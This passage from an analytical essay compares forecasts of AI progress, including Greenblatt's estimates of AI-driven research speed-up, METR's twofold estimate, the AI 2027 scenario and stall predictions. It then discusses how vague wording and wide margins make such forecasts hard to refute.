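Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 has a clearer result. He expected AI to make overall progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. In April he estimated that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic worked as if they were 1.6 times as fast, but that overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research work, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60–80% of progress. If the ratio between the logarithms of the two speed-ups stayed the same, engineers would have to be about four to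 six times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Greenblatt said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. In the spring, he had already raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

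He may have conceded too much. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time gain. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for this gain, Anthropic's test scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 1.4<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. METR's central estimate of a twofold speed-up gives 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7, well above that range.

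There are reasons to prefer METR's figure. METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, and the material that Anthropic removed made METR more confident. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, based on both the current pace and its next models. A company selling shares has a motive to overstate its progress, but it also faces legal penalties for misleading investors. The true factor is probably above Greenblatt's range, though by less than the gap between 1.3 and 1.7 suggests.

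### Whether the errors were equal in size

One way to compare these forecasts is to divide the pace each implied by the actual pace. If progress was 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario was about 54% too fast (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54).

| Forecast | Error in the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, graded in February 2026 | 54% too fast |
| *AI 2027*, graded in August 2026 | 11–43% too fast |
| AI speeds up progress 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, against METR's implied 1.7 | 24–32% too slow |
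| No further progress after GPT-5 | 100% too slow |

A forecast of a complete stall was the worst, with an error about two to nine times that of *AI 2027*. More cautious forecasts of a slowdown did about as well as *AI 2027*. For example, a forecast that progress after GPT-5 would continue at half its actual rate would have been 50% too slow, about as far off as *AI 2027* was in the first grading.

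The comparison favours forecasts of rapid take-off because their most extreme claims cannot yet be checked. Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mainly extrapolates existing trends, though ambitiously. The take-off comes in 2027, when the scenario's pace of progress rises by a factor of ten or more. If AI instead keeps improving at its 2026 rate, the scenario's error will grow within a year from tens of per cent to far more than any error in the table. The main test of the stall forecasts has already happened, because they were about the year or two after they were made.

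### How vague wording protects a forecast

Most claims that AI had hit a wall contained no number or date. A speaker could have meant that pre-training was yielding less, which came true; that new models would disappoint investors, which was true at times; or that AI would stop improving, which was false. The same claim can therefore count as a success or a failure. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code had a number and a date, but he did not specify whose code he meant, which left room to say afterwards that it had come true at his own company.

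Wide margins can have the same effect. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the events they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Those events fill about a year, so they could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years, and take-off at the end of 2031 would still fit the forecast. The range states their uncertainty honestly, but it makes the scenario very hard to refute before the 2030s. Since August 2026 the group has also assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow it down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

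*AI as Normal Technology* is similarly hard to refute. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could transform the economy over thirty years without contradicting it. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is more specific and predicted general AI by 2027. Even so, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) could grade only four of its eight main predictions. Three were on track, and one, that openly available models would fall away, was clearly wrong.

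Careful wording reduces misunderstandings between forecasters but doesn't eliminate them. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute defined a threefold acceleration using a start date, an end date and a hypothetical panel of experts to judge whether two models were equally capable. Some participants' written explanations still suggested that they understood the terms differently. Most of the experts treated threefold acceleration as a sign that general AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on whether it implied that.
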